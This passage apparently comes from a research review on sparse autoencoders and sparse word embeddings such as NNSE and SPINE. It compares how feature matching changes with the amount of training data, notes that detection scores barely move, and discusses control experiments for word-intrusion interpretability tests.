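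Standard scores can also stop improving long before the features stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. It paired features one to one and required each pair to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both encoder and decoder directions.

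| Training tokens | Matched features, BatchTopK | Matched features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Detection scores showed no comparable trend. For one ReLU SAE, the score was 0.703 with 5 million tokens and 0.712 with 500 million. In some settings, SAEs trained on less data scored higher than the reference. The matched shares probably overstate how much is missing after 50 million tokens, because the results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that even two full-length runs would not match completely. But if the detection score measured whether an SAE had found the features that longer training finds, it would have reflected a rise as large as the one from 2 to 29 per cent.

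### The same controls for NNSE and SPINE

The word-embedding studies relied mainly on one control, the original dense vectors. The newer controls have only partial counterparts there:

| Control | SAEs | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Original dimensions | neurons, residual-stream coordinates, embedding dimensions | dense vectors, in most intrusion tests |
| Input without learned structure | Heap and colleagues | random vectors, scored with SEMCAT |
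| Random encoder or decoder | Korznikov and colleagues | not in the intrusion tests of NNSE or SPINE |
| New examples of the same theme | Tian and colleagues | SEMCAT, which counts how many of a category's words rank high |
| Labelled concepts | Klotz and colleagues, with edited images | SEMCAT and ConceptNet, without edits |
| Retraining | Gerasimov and colleagues | Arora and colleagues' atoms, SPINE and SINr |

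Random input would be less likely to produce misleadingly high scores on the word-intrusion test. To check this with NNSE, one could shuffle all the words in the corpus before counting which ones occur together. No group of words would then share a theme, so judges should find the intruder only by chance. In Heap and colleagues' random networks, a feature could score well by responding to a single token. A word list shows each word only once, so a dimension for a single word could not supply the other genuine words in the question. But in an intruder test with passages, the same marked token can appear in all four genuine items and reveal the intruder.

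A frozen encoder can be applied to SPINE, and the result is largely predictable. SPINE's offset and cap never reverse the order of any two words, so with random encoder weights, a dimension's top words would be the words furthest along a random direction in GloVe, apart from ties at the cap. By the rotation argument, such a direction should be about as readable as one of GloVe's own dimensions. The 2018 dense baseline, which scored far below SPINE, therefore largely substitutes for this control. NNSE has no encoder to freeze because it solves for each word's values directly.

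A frozen decoder would be a more informative control for both methods. The dictionary would be fixed at random directions, the method would find sparse values for each word, and judges would score the resulting dimensions. In the closest existing experiment, Templeton used a fixed dictionary of real word vectors and got dimensions about as readable as SPOWV's learned ones. That experiment doesn't show how judges would have scored random directions.
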